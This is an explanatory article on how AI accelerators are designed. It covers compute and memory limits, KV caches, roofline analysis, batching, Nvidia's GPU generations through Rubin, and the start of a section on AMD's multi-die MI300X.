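# How AI chips are designed: GPUs, TPUs, custom accelerators and wafer-scale processors

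## What an AI chip computes and what limits its speed

An AI accelerator is a processor designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Companies use accelerators to train and run AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip originally designed for drawing images. Nvidia is the largest maker of GPUs, and AMD is its main rival. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the GPU's share of accelerator revenue at roughly 80%. Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips. Cerebras, a smaller American company, makes a processor as large as a whole silicon wafer. All of these chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but fetching the numbers often takes longer than multiplying them, and much of the disagreement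 among chip designers comes from this problem.

### Matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer holds a table of numbers called weights, or parameters, and turns a list of input numbers into a list of outputs. To get one output, the chip multiplies each input by a corresponding weight and adds up the products. Engineers call each multiplication and the addition of its product to the running sum a multiply-accumulate (MAC), and count it as two operations. They measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and one PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

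Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the model, each token is a list of several thousand numbers. When a chip sends B tokens at once through a layer with D inputs and F outputs, it multiplies a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix, which takes B × D × F MACs, or 2BDF operations. Each weight is used in one MAC per token, so running a model takes about two operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations for each token.

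That count is for inference, which means running a finished model. Training adds a second stage. Software runs text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that came next, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. This backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One computes the correction for the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error to the layer before. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token. Using that rule, Patel and Singh estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

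The rule counts only the weights that a token uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, so it can use a small share of the weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of the figure for Meta's Llama model with 405 billion weights.

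Training also needs more memory than inference. The chip has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. The most common optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) also stores two running averages for every weight. Developers spread training over thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes its own share of the text, and the chips must add up their corrections to the weights over the network before every update.

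### The parts of an accelerator

The arithmetic units do the multiplying. In an Nvidia GPU, tensor cores do most of this work, and each can multiply small matrices in one instruction. SRAM, a small, fast memory, is close to them on the same piece of silicon. The main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor in the same package. Links connect the accelerator to its neighbours.

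Capacity grows and speed drops with each step away from the arithmetic units. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) gives figures for Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. It has 132 processing blocks with 256 KB of SRAM each, about 34 MB in total, which they can read at a combined rate of around 33 TB/s. The HBM holds 80 GB, over two thousand times as much, but its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can move to and from it, is 3.35 TB/s. The links to other devices are slower still. For the H200, the H100's successor, Nvidia lists 900 GB/s to other GPUs and 128 GB/s to the host computer.

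A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB even at one byte per weight. That fits in HBM but is far too large for SRAM, so the chip must read the weights from HBM every time it uses them. Moving them also takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare prefill to training because both process many tokens in parallel and can keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode cannot keep them busy, since with one user each step multiplies the weight matrices by a single vector, or list of numbers. According to Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025),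 in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, accelerators built before generative models concentrated on matrix-by-matrix multiplication, while the newer models need more matrix-by-vector multiplication and more memory bandwidth to support it.

Decode also has to look back. In the attention step of each layer, the model compares the current token with every earlier one, using two lists of numbers per earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. Recomputing these at every step would be wasteful, so software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size is

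KV cache in bytes = 2 × L × h × d × n × b

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), d the length of each key or value, n the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per number. The leading 2 covers key and value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and keys of length 128, and at 2 bytes per number this comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 GB. At 131,072 tokens the cache reaches 42.9 GB, and the chip rereads all of it for each new token.

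Model designers have some control over how much data a model stores per token. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 405-billion-parameter Llama stores 516 KB of keys and values per token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 KB because it compresses them into one shorter list.

### The roofline

A simple estimate shows which part of the chip holds a given job back. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter in an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives it from two times. The arithmetic takes the number of operations divided by the chip's peak speed. The memory traffic takes the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. A good program fetches the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so the job lasts as long as the larger of the two times. (With no overlap at all it lasts for their sum, which is at most double.) Dividing the operations by the larger time gives

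attainable speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

where arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte moved from memory. On a graph with intensity along the bottom, attainable speed climbs in a straight line until it meets the peak and then runs flat, and the shape gives the roofline model its name. The corner lies at peak speed divided by bandwidth. A job to the left of it is memory-bound, and a job to the right is compute-bound.

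Nvidia advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H200 at 16 bits per number, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zeros in a fixed pattern. Lenovo Press lists both that figure and the ordinary dense speed, which is about 990 TFLOP/s (989 before rounding). The memory delivers 4.8 TB/s, so at the dense speed the H200 must do about 206 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

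When the same chip runs a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights for a single user, it must read 70 GB of weights for each token. That takes 14.6 milliseconds at 4.8 TB/s, so the chip can decode at most about 69 tokens per second. Each token requires 140 billion operations, which at that rate is 9.6 TFLOP/s, just under 1% of peak. The chip performs 2 operations per byte read but would need to perform 206 to reach peak, so ten times the arithmetic throughput would not speed up this job without more memory bandwidth. In a long conversation, the chip must also read a 42.9 GB cache for each token, which lowers the ceiling to about 42 tokens per second.

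Prefill on the same chip does far more arithmetic for each byte read. For a 4,096-token prompt, the H200 reads the 70 GB of weights once and uses them for all 4,096 tokens, which comes to about 8,000 operations per byte. Ignoring attention, it could process about 7,000 prompt tokens per second at peak, a hundred times its decode rate.

Real systems fall short of both the arithmetic and the bandwidth limits. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, H100s reach 80–85% of their advertised peak arithmetic speed in practice, and TPUs reach close to 95%. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed single-user decode on four Nvidia GPUs, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one of these models with a short context, the L4, a cheap card with 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100 reached 27%, so it was only about four times as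 fast as the L4 despite having eleven times the bandwidth.

Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead, the time the host processor takes to start each kernel. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator, and a fast GPU finishes each one so quickly that starting them takes up a large part of the total time. Chen tested this explanation by recording the whole sequence of kernels once and replaying it, which made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. The larger gain on the H100 fits the explanation, but its replayed step still took more than twice the time the roofline predicts, so launch overhead can account for only part of the gap. Chen's tests also used general-purpose software. Production serving systems already use the replay technique, so the roofline is probably a better guide to them than Chen's 27% suggests.

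### What batching changes

The usual way to keep the arithmetic units busy is to serve many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user in the batch. When a batch of B tokens is multiplied by a D × F weight matrix at 16 bits, the ratio of operations to bytes is BDF / (BD + DF + BF), which is roughly B when B is small next to D and F. How To Scale Your Model calculates that Google's TPU v5e becomes compute-bound at about 240 tokens per batch, or 120 if the weights are stored in 8 bits and the arithmetic stays at 16. The corresponding figure for the H200 with 8-bit weights is 103.

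Batching doesn't raise the intensity of attention, because users share the model's weights but each conversation has its own KV cache. Doubling the batch therefore doubles both the operations and the bytes. Zadouri and colleagues calculate attention's intensity for a long context at 16 bits. With ordinary heads, it is about 1 operation per byte at any batch size. Many newer models let several query heads share one key-value head, which raises intensity to about the size of the group, 8 in Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's compressed cache raises it to about twice the number of query heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 query heads, so its intensity is about 256 operations per byte, not far below the H100's corner at 295. However, if the heads are divided among several chips, each chip must hold a full copy of the compressed cache.

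The 70-billion-parameter example shows how the two effects combine. The weights leave 71 GB of the H200's 141 GB of memory free, enough for 52 conversations of 4,096 tokens. With all 52 running, each decode step reads about 140 GB and takes 29 milliseconds. The chip produces nearly 1,800 tokens per second, 26 times as many as with a single user, but each user gets 34 per second, half as many as before. The memory is then full, while the arithmetic units run at only about a quarter of peak.

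More memory would not fully solve this. As the batch grows, reading the weights becomes negligible next to reading the caches, and intensity in this example levels off at about 112 operations per byte for contexts of 4,096 tokens and 11 for contexts of 131,072. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for looped language models, which run the same layers several times. When users do not share a cache, intensity approaches a limit as the batch grows, and the limit is lower for longer contexts. For the two GPUs in that analysis, the limit was 5 to 22 times below the intensity the chips needed, and only contexts under about 200 tokens would have raised it enough.

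*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) profiled four models on an H100. When the number of simultaneous requests to one of them, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 1 to 256, throughput rose only 33.8 times, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. The profiles showed that memory was the limit, although engineers had commonly attributed such plateaus to a lack of arithmetic capacity. The attention kernels' arithmetic intensity barely changed as the batch grew, and they spent more than half of their cycles stalled while waiting for data from memory. All four models were small and had one key-value head for every query head, which is the least favourable case, so newer models should plateau at larger batch sizes.

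### Links as a third roof

When several chips share a model, the same reasoning applies to the connections between them. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of two TPUs that each multiply half of a matrix and then exchange partial sums. Arithmetic and traffic both grow in proportion to the batch size, so a larger batch doesn't help when the link is the bottleneck, as it does when memory is. Whether the chips are compute-bound depends instead on the layer's width, D. With links of 45 GB/s in each direction, D must exceed 8,755.

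Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on the links between chips, because tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold the sub-networks, or experts, that process them. Zhao and colleagues estimate how much this limits DeepSeek-V3's decoding speed, with one expert per chip and 32 tokens at a time. Each exchange takes 121 microseconds over network cards that carry 50 GB/s. Each of the model's 61 layers takes the time of two exchanges, which adds up to 14.8 milliseconds and caps decoding at 67 tokens per second per user, however fast the chips are. With the 900 GB/s links that join 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack, an exchange takes 6.7 microseconds and the cap rises to about 1,200.

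Zhao and colleagues present the higher number as purely theoretical, and it is surely too high, because the calculation counts bandwidth but leaves out the fixed delay before a message arrives. That delay takes up a larger share of the time in shorter transfers. Ma and Patterson argue that it matters more than bandwidth for the small, frequent messages of decode, and that designers who built their networks for training were wrong to prioritize bandwidth.

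### The memory wall

Computer architects call the growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Zadouri and colleagues cite a broader trend in which arithmetic speed grows about 3× every two years and HBM bandwidth grows 1.6×.

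HBM has improved a good deal. A stack's bandwidth is the speed of each data pin times the number of pins. The newest generation, HBM4, gets most of its added bandwidth from doubling the number of pins to 2,048. The table follows Ma and Patterson.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Maximum capacity per stack (GB) | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
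| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin |

Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening, but since 2022 it has done so only at very low precision. Wccftech reports Nvidia's figures for Rubin as 22 TB/s of HBM4 bandwidth, 4 PFLOP/s at 16 bits and 33 TFLOP/s at 64 bits. Each of its eight memory stacks therefore supplies 2.75 TB/s, compared with 2 TB/s in the industry standard that Business Wire reported in 2025. Rubin has 4.6 times the H200's bandwidth and about 4 times its 16-bit arithmetic speed, but its plain 64-bit arithmetic is no faster. Its corner at 16 bits is therefore about 182 operations per byte, lower than the H200's 206 and the H100's 295. At 4 bits, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs reaches 3.6 million TFLOP/s, or about 50 PFLOP/s per GPU, which puts the corner above 2,000 operations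 per byte. Lower-precision numbers also take up fewer bytes, which offsets some of this increase but not all of it.

Cost is a clearer problem. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DRAM had been getting cheaper by both measures until a surge in demand raised the price of all memory in 2026. Designers can still buy more bandwidth, but each generation of HBM has made up a larger share of the total cost.

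### Four ways to build the chip

Designers have responded in four broad ways. Nvidia and AMD make programmable GPUs and surround them with large amounts of HBM. Google's TPU uses a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate cells that pass data from neighbour to neighbour, so that each number read from SRAM is used in many MACs. A compiler plans these movements in advance. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the largest buyers of accelerators, design chips around their own workloads. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq set out to hold the whole model in on-chip SRAM, but Ma and Patterson point out that language models soon outgrew it and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

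These approaches overlap. Reuther and colleagues group Amazon's Trainium with the TPU as "tensor" designs, and Meta's MTIA with Cerebras's wafer as "manycore" designs, so Amazon and Meta are more alike in their business position than in the type of circuit they use.

Designers disagree about how programmable a chip should be, since flexible hardware takes up silicon and power that could be used for arithmetic or memory. They also disagree about where to put the memory and how few bits a number needs. Halving the bits per weight would double the limit of 69 tokens per second calculated above. Whether one chip should serve every purpose is also an open question. A chip with enough arithmetic units for fast prefill leaves almost all of them idle when it decodes for a single user, while a chip with only enough for that decoding would take a hundred times as long to process the prompt.

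## The case for programmable GPUs: Nvidia from Kepler to Rubin

Designing an AI chip takes years, and the models it will run can change in that time. Nvidia announced its V100 GPU in May 2017 and advertised its speed on ResNet-50, a network that recognizes objects in images. A month later, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s. People who favour GPUs conclude from cases like this that a chip should be able to run any program that splits into many parallel parts, and that special circuits for matrix arithmetic should be built into that general-purpose chip.

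Models have kept changing since. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) describes the shift from dense models, which use every weight for each token, to mixture-of-experts models, which need far more traffic between chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), covering a talk by Nvidia, reports that typical inputs grew from 1,000–32,000 tokens to 100,000–400,000 when models began to work as agents. DeepSeek's compressed KV cache raised the arithmetic intensity of attention so much that a chip balanced for the old kind of attention would be poorly suited to the new kind.

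These examples only partly support the argument. All of these models still spend most of their operations on matrix multiplication, so a chip that did little else could have run them too. Programmability matters more for the steps between the multiplications, which have changed more often.

### Streaming multiprocessors and warps

A GPU contains many copies of one processing block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). The V100 has 80 SMs, the H100 has 132 and Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, has 224. Each SM in the V100 contains 64 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, 64 for integers, 32 for 64-bit arithmetic and 8 tensor cores (Nvidia, 2017). Each SM also has SRAM, registers (small stores for the numbers in use) and schedulers that choose the next instruction.

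A programmer writes instructions for one thread, which might compute a single element of the output, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it on different data. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32. All 32 execute the same instruction together, so the SM fetches and decodes it once for the whole warp. Each SM can hold 64 warps, and when one is waiting for data from memory, the SM switches to another. The V100 can hold 163,840 threads at once.

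Running threads in lockstep wastes time when a program branches. If half of a warp's threads take one side of a branch and half take the other, the SM runs one side while 16 threads sit idle, then runs the other side. Until Volta, the generation that includes the V100, each warp had only one program counter, the record of which instruction comes next. Threads on opposite sides of a branch could not exchange data until they rejoined, and a program in which one waited for the other could freeze. Volta gave every thread its own counter, which prevents this freeze, but branching still leaves threads idle.

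Nvidia also made the V100's SRAM easier to use. Programmers can place data in part of it by hand, which is laborious, or rely on an automatic cache. Nvidia found that a set of programs rewritten to rely on the cache ran 30% slower than the hand-placed versions on the previous generation, Pascal, but only 7% slower on the V100's generation, Volta.

### How a tensor core works

The V100's 5,120 ordinary 32-bit cores each perform one MAC per clock cycle. At 1.53 billion cycles per second, that comes to 15.7 TFLOP/s. Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced with this chip, reach a much higher speed by working on small matrices. Slides from a workshop at OLCF (2018), the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, write the operation as

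D = AB + C

where all four letters stand for 4 × 4 matrices. A and B hold 16-bit numbers, while C and D can hold 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. For the element of D in row i and column j, the tensor core computes

d_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + a_i3 b_3j + a_i4 b_4j + c_ij

This takes four MACs, and D has 16 elements, so the whole operation takes 64. Each tensor core performs 64 MACs per clock cycle. It keeps the products at full precision and can add them in 32 bits, which limits the rounding error in long sums. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, so its peak is 64 × 2 × 640 × 1.53 × 10^9, or 125 TFLOP/s. This is eight times the 32-bit speed of the ordinary cores.

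Software cuts large matrices into tiles and uses the D from one step as the C for the next, so the sums build up in place. The threads of a warp work together on a 16 × 16 × 16 multiplication, which takes 4,096 MACs. An ordinary instruction performs 32 MACs per warp, so this multiplication would take 128 ordinary instructions but takes far fewer on tensor cores. Tensor cores also read less data, because a 4 × 4 step reads 32 numbers from A and B and uses each one four times. An n × n tile takes n³ MACs but only 2n² input numbers, so larger tiles do more arithmetic per number read. Later tensor cores perform more MACs per cycle and accept larger matrices, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes.

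Faster tensor cores use up their inputs sooner, so Nvidia had to find better ways to supply them. On Volta, the threads had to calculate addresses and copy the tiles themselves. Hopper, the H100's generation, added a Tensor Memory Accelerator, which copies tiles between the main memory and the SM's SRAM while the tensor cores work on earlier ones. Larger tiles also need more room for their running sums. A block of 128 × 256 sums at 32 bits takes up 128 KB, half of the registers in an SM. The next generation, Blackwell, therefore added a separate memory for the tensor cores to each SM, called Tensor Memory.

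Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix involves summing over K. Rubin's tensor cores can process twice the length along K at once as Blackwell's, so a multiplication that took four passes on Blackwell can take two on Rubin. Nvidia says it made this change because, when many GPUs share a model, each one computes a smaller slice of the output, but K often stays large.

### The generations from Kepler to Rubin

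The K40, a Kepler GPU from 2013, served scientific computing and early neural networks, and had 960 cores for 64-bit arithmetic. Its Maxwell successor, the M40, used the same 28-nanometre manufacturing process, so Nvidia could not rely on smaller transistors for more speed. Nvidia cut the 64-bit cores to 96 and raised 32-bit speed by 35%, on a die 9% larger.

Pascal's P100 was Nvidia's first GPU with HBM, which gave it more than twice the memory bandwidth of any Maxwell card, although it held only 16 GB when one Maxwell card had 32 GB. It also introduced hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which ran twice as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the ordinary cores and used half as many bytes per number.

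Volta's tensor cores made arithmetic so fast that memory bandwidth became the more common limit. To reach peak 16-bit speed, a program had to perform about 29 operations per byte moved to or from memory on the earlier P100, and 139 on the Volta-based V100.

Volta's tensor cores accepted only one 16-bit format, whose narrow range forced developers to guard against numbers too large or too small for it. Ampere, in 2020, added a 16-bit format with a wider range and a mode that let 32-bit programs use tensor cores. It could also skip zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Hopper added faster copying and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

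By then, Nvidia was making dies close to the largest size that chip-making equipment can print in one exposure. Blackwell joined two such dies into one GPU and added 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin also has two dies, but some of its changes concern work that tensor cores cannot do. In attention, a step called softmax computes exponentials to turn scores into weights, and it had begun to limit how much the faster matrix units could speed up attention. Rubin computes two to four times as many exponentials per SM per clock cycle as the first Blackwell chips.

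The table gives Nvidia's peak ratings, except for Rubin's power. Nvidia's specifications omit that figure, but Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised it by 500 W to 2,300 W.

| GPU and generation | Year | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Lowest floating-point precision | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40, Kepler | 2013 | – (5 at 32 bits) | 32 bits | 12 | 0.29 | 235 |
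| M40, Maxwell | 2015 | – (7 at 32 bits) | 32 bits | 24 | 0.29 | 250 |
| P100, Pascal | 2016 | 21 | 16 bits | 16 | 0.73 | 300 |
| V100, Volta | 2017 | 125 | 16 bits | 16 or 32 | 0.90 | 300 |
| A100, Ampere | 2020 | 312 | 16 bits | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100, Hopper | 2022 | 989 | 8 bits | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B300, Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2,250 | 4 bits | 270 | 8 | 1,100 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 4 bits | 288 | 19.2 | 2,300 |

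Rubin's bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s, lower than the 22 TB/s Nvidia first announced. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), Nvidia revised the specifications in October 2026 and described the earlier ones as preliminary targets. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected early shipments to reach only about 20 TB/s, because Nvidia had asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard. The lower bandwidth raises Rubin's roofline corner at 16 bits from 182 to about 208 operations per byte, almost the same as the H200's.

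Nvidia lists two speeds for Rubin at 4 bits, 50 PFLOP/s for "inference" and 35 PFLOP/s for "training". The chip reaches the higher speed only by skipping zeros, and the lower one is its dense speed. Dense inference is therefore also limited to 35 PFLOP/s, which puts the corner at about 1,800 operations per byte.

Rubin's gains are larger at low precision. Its dense speed is 3.9 times the B300's at 8 bits but 1.8 times at 16 bits. Since its reported power is 2.1 times the B300's, it does less 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the B300 when both run at full power. Most buyers may never run Rubin at full power. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 W per GPU, and that has to cover everything, including host processors, networking and cooling.

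### The rack as the unit of design

Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over the company's NVLink links. Counting both directions, each V100 could move 300 GB/s, each H200 can move 900 GB/s and each Rubin GPU can move 3 TB/s. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. The domain grew from 8 GPUs in Nvidia's standard Hopper servers to 72 in its Blackwell and Rubin racks. In a Rubin rack, nine sets of switches let any GPU send data directly to any other. Each Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM with a combined bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s.

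A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight, more than a single Rubin GPU can hold. With only 8 GPUs in a domain, much of a large mixture-of-experts model's traffic also has to go over a slower network.

Nvidia has also tried to shorten the delay before each transfer is usable. Ma and Patterson consider this delay more important than bandwidth for decode. On Blackwell, the sending GPU waits until its data has arrived and then changes a flag that the receiver keeps checking. On Rubin, the receiver detects when the data is complete by counting the incoming writes, without a separate flag.

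These changes allow Nvidia to judge its products by the output of a whole data center. Nvidia reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, ran DeepSeek's R1 model on a Rubin rack and got ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as on a Blackwell rack. In a SemiAnalysis benchmark that ServeTheHome describes, Rubin's advantage over the newer Blackwell Ultra rack grew as the speed for each user increased, reaching as much as 30 times.

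The chip's ratings cannot explain gains this large, because both power and bandwidth have only slightly more than doubled since the B300. Links and software probably account for part of the difference. The choice of speed also matters. A rack running near its maximum speed per user can serve very few users at once, so almost any newer rack will look far better at that speed. Both tests also compare Nvidia's racks only with its own older ones, so they don't show whether a GPU is better than a more specialized chip. ServeTheHome suggests Nvidia has a commercial reason to focus on the data center, because a competitor with a single fast chip then has to match a whole system.

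### How fast Nvidia's GPUs have improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each measure. A quantity that grows as e^(βt) doubles every ln 2 / β years, which gave these results for the full set:

| Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 1.43 |
| Dense 32-bit speed | 1.67 |
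| 64-bit speed | 2.05–3.79 |
| Memory size | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 |
| Launch price | 5.03 |
| Power | 15 |

The slow growth in power reflects the many ordinary cards in the data, since 60 of the 102 draw between 200 and 300 W. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, power doubled every 8.45 years. It has risen much faster recently, doubling about every three years from 300 W for the V100 to 2,300 W for Rubin.

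The 1.43-year figure also includes two improvements that Nvidia cannot repeat, the switch to 16-bit hardware and then to tensor cores, which together raised speed about tenfold. GPUs made before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' 32-bit speed instead. From the V100 to Rubin, dense 16-bit speed grew 32-fold in nine years, a doubling every 1.8 years, and since the H100 it has doubled every two years. Bandwidth has grown faster than speed since the H100, so the long-run gap between speed and bandwidth is a poor guide to the latest chips.

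Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented a much faster trend, known as Huang's law. The 2024 version shows a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. It compares 19 TFLOP/s on a P100 with 20,000 TFLOP/s on a B200, the first Blackwell GPU. However, the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip skips zeros. The B200's dense 16-bit speed is about 2,250 TFLOP/s, 118 times the P100's. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes from shorter numbers and skipped zeros.

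Del Sozzo and colleagues object that mixing precisions overstates past progress and makes a worse forecast, because designers cannot keep halving the number of bits. They are right about the forecast, since 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching one. As a description of the past, Huang's comparison is fairer for models that work well at 4 bits, because their users get the extra speed.

Other choices of method also change the estimated growth rate. The research institute Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. Epoch AI studied a wider range of devices and treated tensor cores and ordinary cores as separate trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them because both compete for the same area on the chip. Combining them seems better for measuring the speed available to AI developers, who use whichever unit is faster.

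### The cost of generality

That competition for area is also the main argument against GPUs. Each SM needs schedulers, registers for up to 2,048 threads, and cores for integers and for 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers. The V100 also has 320 texture units for graphics. These parts use silicon and energy that a specialized chip could devote to matrix arithmetic or SRAM. The V100's ordinary cores run twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, but even then they reach only a quarter of the speed of its tensor cores.

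Nvidia answered in 2017 that tensor cores had greatly increased speed "at only modest area and power costs", so customers did not have to choose between a programmable chip and a fast one. That claim covers the area and power that matrix units add to a GPU, whereas critics object to the area and power used by the rest of the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that chip companies rarely publish the details needed to measure each part's area, so outsiders cannot easily check either side's case.

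The energy objection has weakened as tensor core operations have grown, because each instruction now covers much more arithmetic. The strength of the area objection depends on the workload. When a chip decodes for a single user, its arithmetic units are almost entirely idle, so replacing the general-purpose parts with more arithmetic units would gain nothing, although more SRAM might help. In training and prefill, extra matrix units could do useful work, so the objection is more serious.

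Nvidia itself has moved both toward and away from specialization. It cut 64-bit arithmetic, which is needed for scientific computing but not for language models, from a peak in the H100 to just over 1 TFLOP/s in the B300. Rubin brings it back up to 33 TFLOP/s, and Nvidia sells a version for scientific simulation. Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, also no longer relies on GPUs alone. It offers racks of specialized Groq chips to run alongside Rubin for faster inference.

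## The case for GPUs built from several dies: AMD Instinct

AMD's Instinct GPUs are programmable, like Nvidia's, and differ mainly in how they are assembled. Through the Hopper generation, Nvidia made each of its leading GPUs from a single large die. Since 2023, AMD has built each top Instinct GPU from about a dozen dies in one package. AMD argues that this wastes less silicon and lets it pay for the newest manufacturing process only where that process helps. AMD has also consistently put more memory in the package than Nvidia has.

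### Why large dies are expensive

Chip factories print circuits on a silicon wafer 300 mm across by shining light through a patterned mask, called a reticle, onto one rectangle at a time. Standard machines can expose a rectangle of at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm², and an ordinary die cannot be larger than this "reticle limit". The H100's die measures 814 mm², which left Nvidia almost no room to make it larger.

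Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8 cm² die yields about 45% and a 1 cm² die about 90%. A wafer has an area of about 707 cm². Ignoring waste at the edges, it holds 88 of the large dies, of which about 40 work, or 707 of the small ones, of which about 640 work. Eight small dies have the same total area as one large die, so the wafer supplies 80 processors' worth of working silicon instead of 40.

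This gain depends on testing the small dies before assembly. If they were not tested, all eight would work in only 45% of assemblies, the same as the yield of the large die.

The formula also exaggerates the problem, because designers include spare parts and switch off faulty ones. The H100's die has 144 SMs, but Nvidia enables only 132, so it can still use many dies that have defects. AMD does the same on its small dies, and Cerebras applies the idea to a whole wafer. The difference in yield is therefore probably smaller than a factor of two, but neither AMD nor Nvidia publishes the figures needed to confirm this.

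### The MI300X, layer by layer

AMD's MI250X, from 2021, joined two identical dies that worked as two processors. The MI300X, from 2023, contains twelve chiplets (small dies meant to be joined to others) but works as one processor.

The top layer consists of eight compute dies, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes on its 5-nanometre process. Each die has 40 compute units, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's SMs. AMD enables 38 on each die, for a total of 304. A compute unit's matrix cores perform 2,048 operations per clock cycle at 16 bits. At 2.1 billion cycles per second, the 304 units together reach 1,307 TFLOP/s, about a third more than the H100.

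Each pair of compute dies sits on one of four base dies, which TSMC makes on an older 6-nanometre process. AMD calls the base dies input-output dies because they contain the connections to memory and to other GPUs. Together they also hold 256 MB of SRAM, which caches data from the HBM and can supply 17.2 TB/s. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unveils Instinct MI300X GPU and MI300A APU* reports that AMD attaches the two layers by hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly, without solder. The pads can be much smaller than solder bumps, so many more connections fit in the same area.

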